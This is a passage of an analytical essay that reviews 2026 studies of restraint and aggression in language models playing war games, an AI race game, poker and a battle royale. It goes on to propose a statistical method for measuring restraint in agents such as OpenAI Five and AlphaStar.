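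GPT-5.2's restraint may have other explanations. Payne assumes that each leader's goal was the security of the state, but the simulation didn't state this explicitly. If GPT-5.2 took avoiding nuclear war to be part of its job, it wasn't sacrificing its goal by holding back. It also tended to expect milder moves from its opponents than they made, so some of its restraint may have been misjudgement. The games with deadlines used different scenarios from the others, and there were few games of either kind.

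The models' restraint, if it was real, lasted while defeat was gradual but mostly ended when a deadline made defeat certain. The penalty in the simplified model of AlphaStar has a similar effect, because it preserves a habit only while breaking it would gain little. Payne also found that no model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding something, so the models held back only by using less force.

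Language models can learn aggression as well as restraint from human text. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) cites work by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in which language models could be more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the US and China. The 2026 paper asks whether the cultural associations of a particular language, such as Japanese, can strengthen a model's restraint. This resembles AlphaStar's human prior, since the model would learn restraint from what people had written.

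Choices labelled "safe" are easy to misread. In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play companies racing to develop AI. In each round, a company chooses Safe, which moves it forward 1 step, or Unsafe, which moves it forward 1.5 steps and gives it a larger immediate payoff. The leader at the end wins a prize of 100 but may then lose everything. The risk of that loss is a preset maximum multiplied by the share of rounds in which the company chose Unsafe.

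For a race of nine rounds against a rival who always plays Safe, the average payoffs work out as follows:

| Maximum risk | Always Safe | Always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109 |
| 60% | 59 | 49 |
| 90% | 59 | 12 |

Playing Safe is the better way to earn points when the maximum risk is 90%, and it sacrifices points only when the risk is 10%. A count of Safe choices that combined these conditions would therefore not separate restraint from good strategy.

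Pham and colleagues also tested whether the models understood the game. Some models recalled the rules well but were poor at tracking the state of the race or calculating expected payoffs. Giving them the correct arithmetic, or just changing how they had to label their answers, could change their later choices, so a model may play Safe because it has miscalculated.

Poker shows more clearly how styles differ. In *Behavioural Signatures of Risk-Sensitive Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Rong, Huang and colleagues (2026) had six models play in sessions of 100 hands. When six copies of GPT-5.4 played each other, they chose to enter about 45% of hands, while the three most cautious models entered 18–23%. Because tables had six players, each model necessarily won about one hand in six against its own copies.

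The styles mattered more when different models shared a table. GPT-5.4 won 30.8% of hands there, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most cautious, won 8.1%. These figures don't show that caution cost Gemini money, because they measure hands won rather than profit, and Gemini won more chips per winning hand (163 on average, compared with 130). Most models also became more cautious when Rong and colleagues raised the cost of playing or gave one player fewer chips than the rest. That could be sensible or too timid, but nothing suggests that the models were sparing their opponents.

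An informal experiment came closer to the fast, violent games that OpenAI Five and AlphaStar played. In *A Robot is Sprinting Towards You*, Liang (2026) ran 30 games of a battle royale, in which players fight until one is left, with eleven language models. Grok 4.1 Fast won 13 games (43%). Claude Sonnet 4.6, which kept proposing alliances and telling the others where it was, won five. GPT-5.4 killed the most opponents, 38, but won only two games.

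Claude won five games, while eleven equal players would win about 2.7 each, so its record doesn't suggest that it put friendship before victory. Five wins could be luck, since a player with no advantage would win at least that many about 13% of the time. An alliance can also be a way to survive against ten opponents, though telling everyone your position looks like a poor way to do it. GPT-5.4's record shows that playing aggressively is not the same as winning.

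Liang was in the first week of a job at OpenRouter, which sells access to language models, and published the results on the company's blog. The 30 games weren't independent trials, because the models could edit notes about themselves between games. The experiment is suggestive at best, and newer models have since replaced several of the ones that played in these studies.

### How to measure restraint

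A better test would be to find positions in which several choices give nearly the same chance of winning, and count how often the agent picks the gentlest one. Comparing plans that last 20 or 30 seconds, such as attacking, holding a position or retreating, and then returning control to the agent would work better than comparing single actions. Each OpenAI Five hero made 7.5 decisions a second, and most of them hardly affected the result, so almost all single actions would count as ties.

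OpenAI Five's own estimate of its chance of winning could help find suitable positions. Berner and colleagues trained a small network to produce this estimate from the agent's internal state, using 30-second pieces of games. They labelled the last piece of each game with the result, and every earlier piece with the network's own prediction at the end of that piece, so information about the result gradually spread back to the start of the game.

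But the network rates positions, not plans. AlphaStar's developers faced a similar problem, since the game offers far too many actions to estimate a value for each, and they used the predicted value of the next position instead. For a reliable comparison, researchers would have to restart the game from the same position many times and play it out under each plan. If n is the number of games per plan and the position is roughly even, the margin of error for the difference between two plans is about

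1.96 × √(0.5 / n).

Reducing the margin of error to two percentage points takes about 4,800 games per plan for each position. That is many games for one position, but far fewer than either agent played in training.

Researchers could then work out how much the agent would give up to be gentle. Let d be the number of percentage points by which the gentler plan's chance of winning exceeds the other's (negative if it is worse), and let q be the probability that the agent picks the gentler plan. They could fit

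ln(q / (1 − q)) = a + b × d.

The number a measures the agent's preference for the gentler plan when both plans are equally likely to win, and a/b is how many percentage points less likely to win the gentler plan must be before the agent becomes indifferent. If a is 0.5 and b is 0.25, for example, the agent picks the gentler plan 62% of the time when the chances are equal and becomes indifferent when that plan is two points less likely to win. An agent that chose only by the chance of winning should have an a near zero.

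A "gentler" plan could be one that loses fewer of the agent's own units, destroys fewer enemy units or produces a lead that varies less in size, and researchers should measure these separately. Destroying fewer enemy units would be the strongest evidence of restraint, because an agent may save its own units only out of a habit that usually helps it win. Researchers should also check that the agent can carry out both the gentler and the harsher plan. Otherwise they might mistake a missing skill for restraint, as with OpenAI Five's frame timing.

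To find out where a preference came from, they would have to train agents under different conditions:

| What happens to the preference for gentler plans | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| It disappears without the penalties for death and lost health | the designers' caution |
| It disappears when training drops the human prior | a habit inherited from people |
| It appears only under an action cap | the gentler plan takes fewer commands, or the cap changed what the agent learned |
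| It survives all these changes and grows during training | restraint that training on outcomes produced |

It would be better to test AlphaStar by dropping the penalty for departing from human play late in training than by removing the human data from the start, because agents trained without that data were very weak. Agents with and without an action cap should each train under their own conditions, so that their habits suit their abilities.

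Comparing saved versions from different stages of training would show whether the preference grew with skill. Both projects kept many such versions, including almost 900 players in AlphaStar's league. Researchers would also need several training runs, because a single run could produce a gentle or destructive habit by chance. Berner and colleagues found that four small runs differed by about two points on their skill scale despite identical settings.

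Outsiders don't have the trained AlphaStar, but they could start by testing restraint in a much simpler environment. *Direct Policy Gradients* (2019) uses a grid in which an agent moves left or right four times. Moving left every time always earns 0 points. Moving right every time loses a third of a point on each of the first three moves and then earns a random amount that averages 1, so this path also averages 0. With one setting of the learning rule, the agent almost always took the predictable path, and with another it split its choices evenly. To test restraint, outsiders could add a bystander to one of two equally rewarding paths in this grid and give no points for hurting or sparing it.
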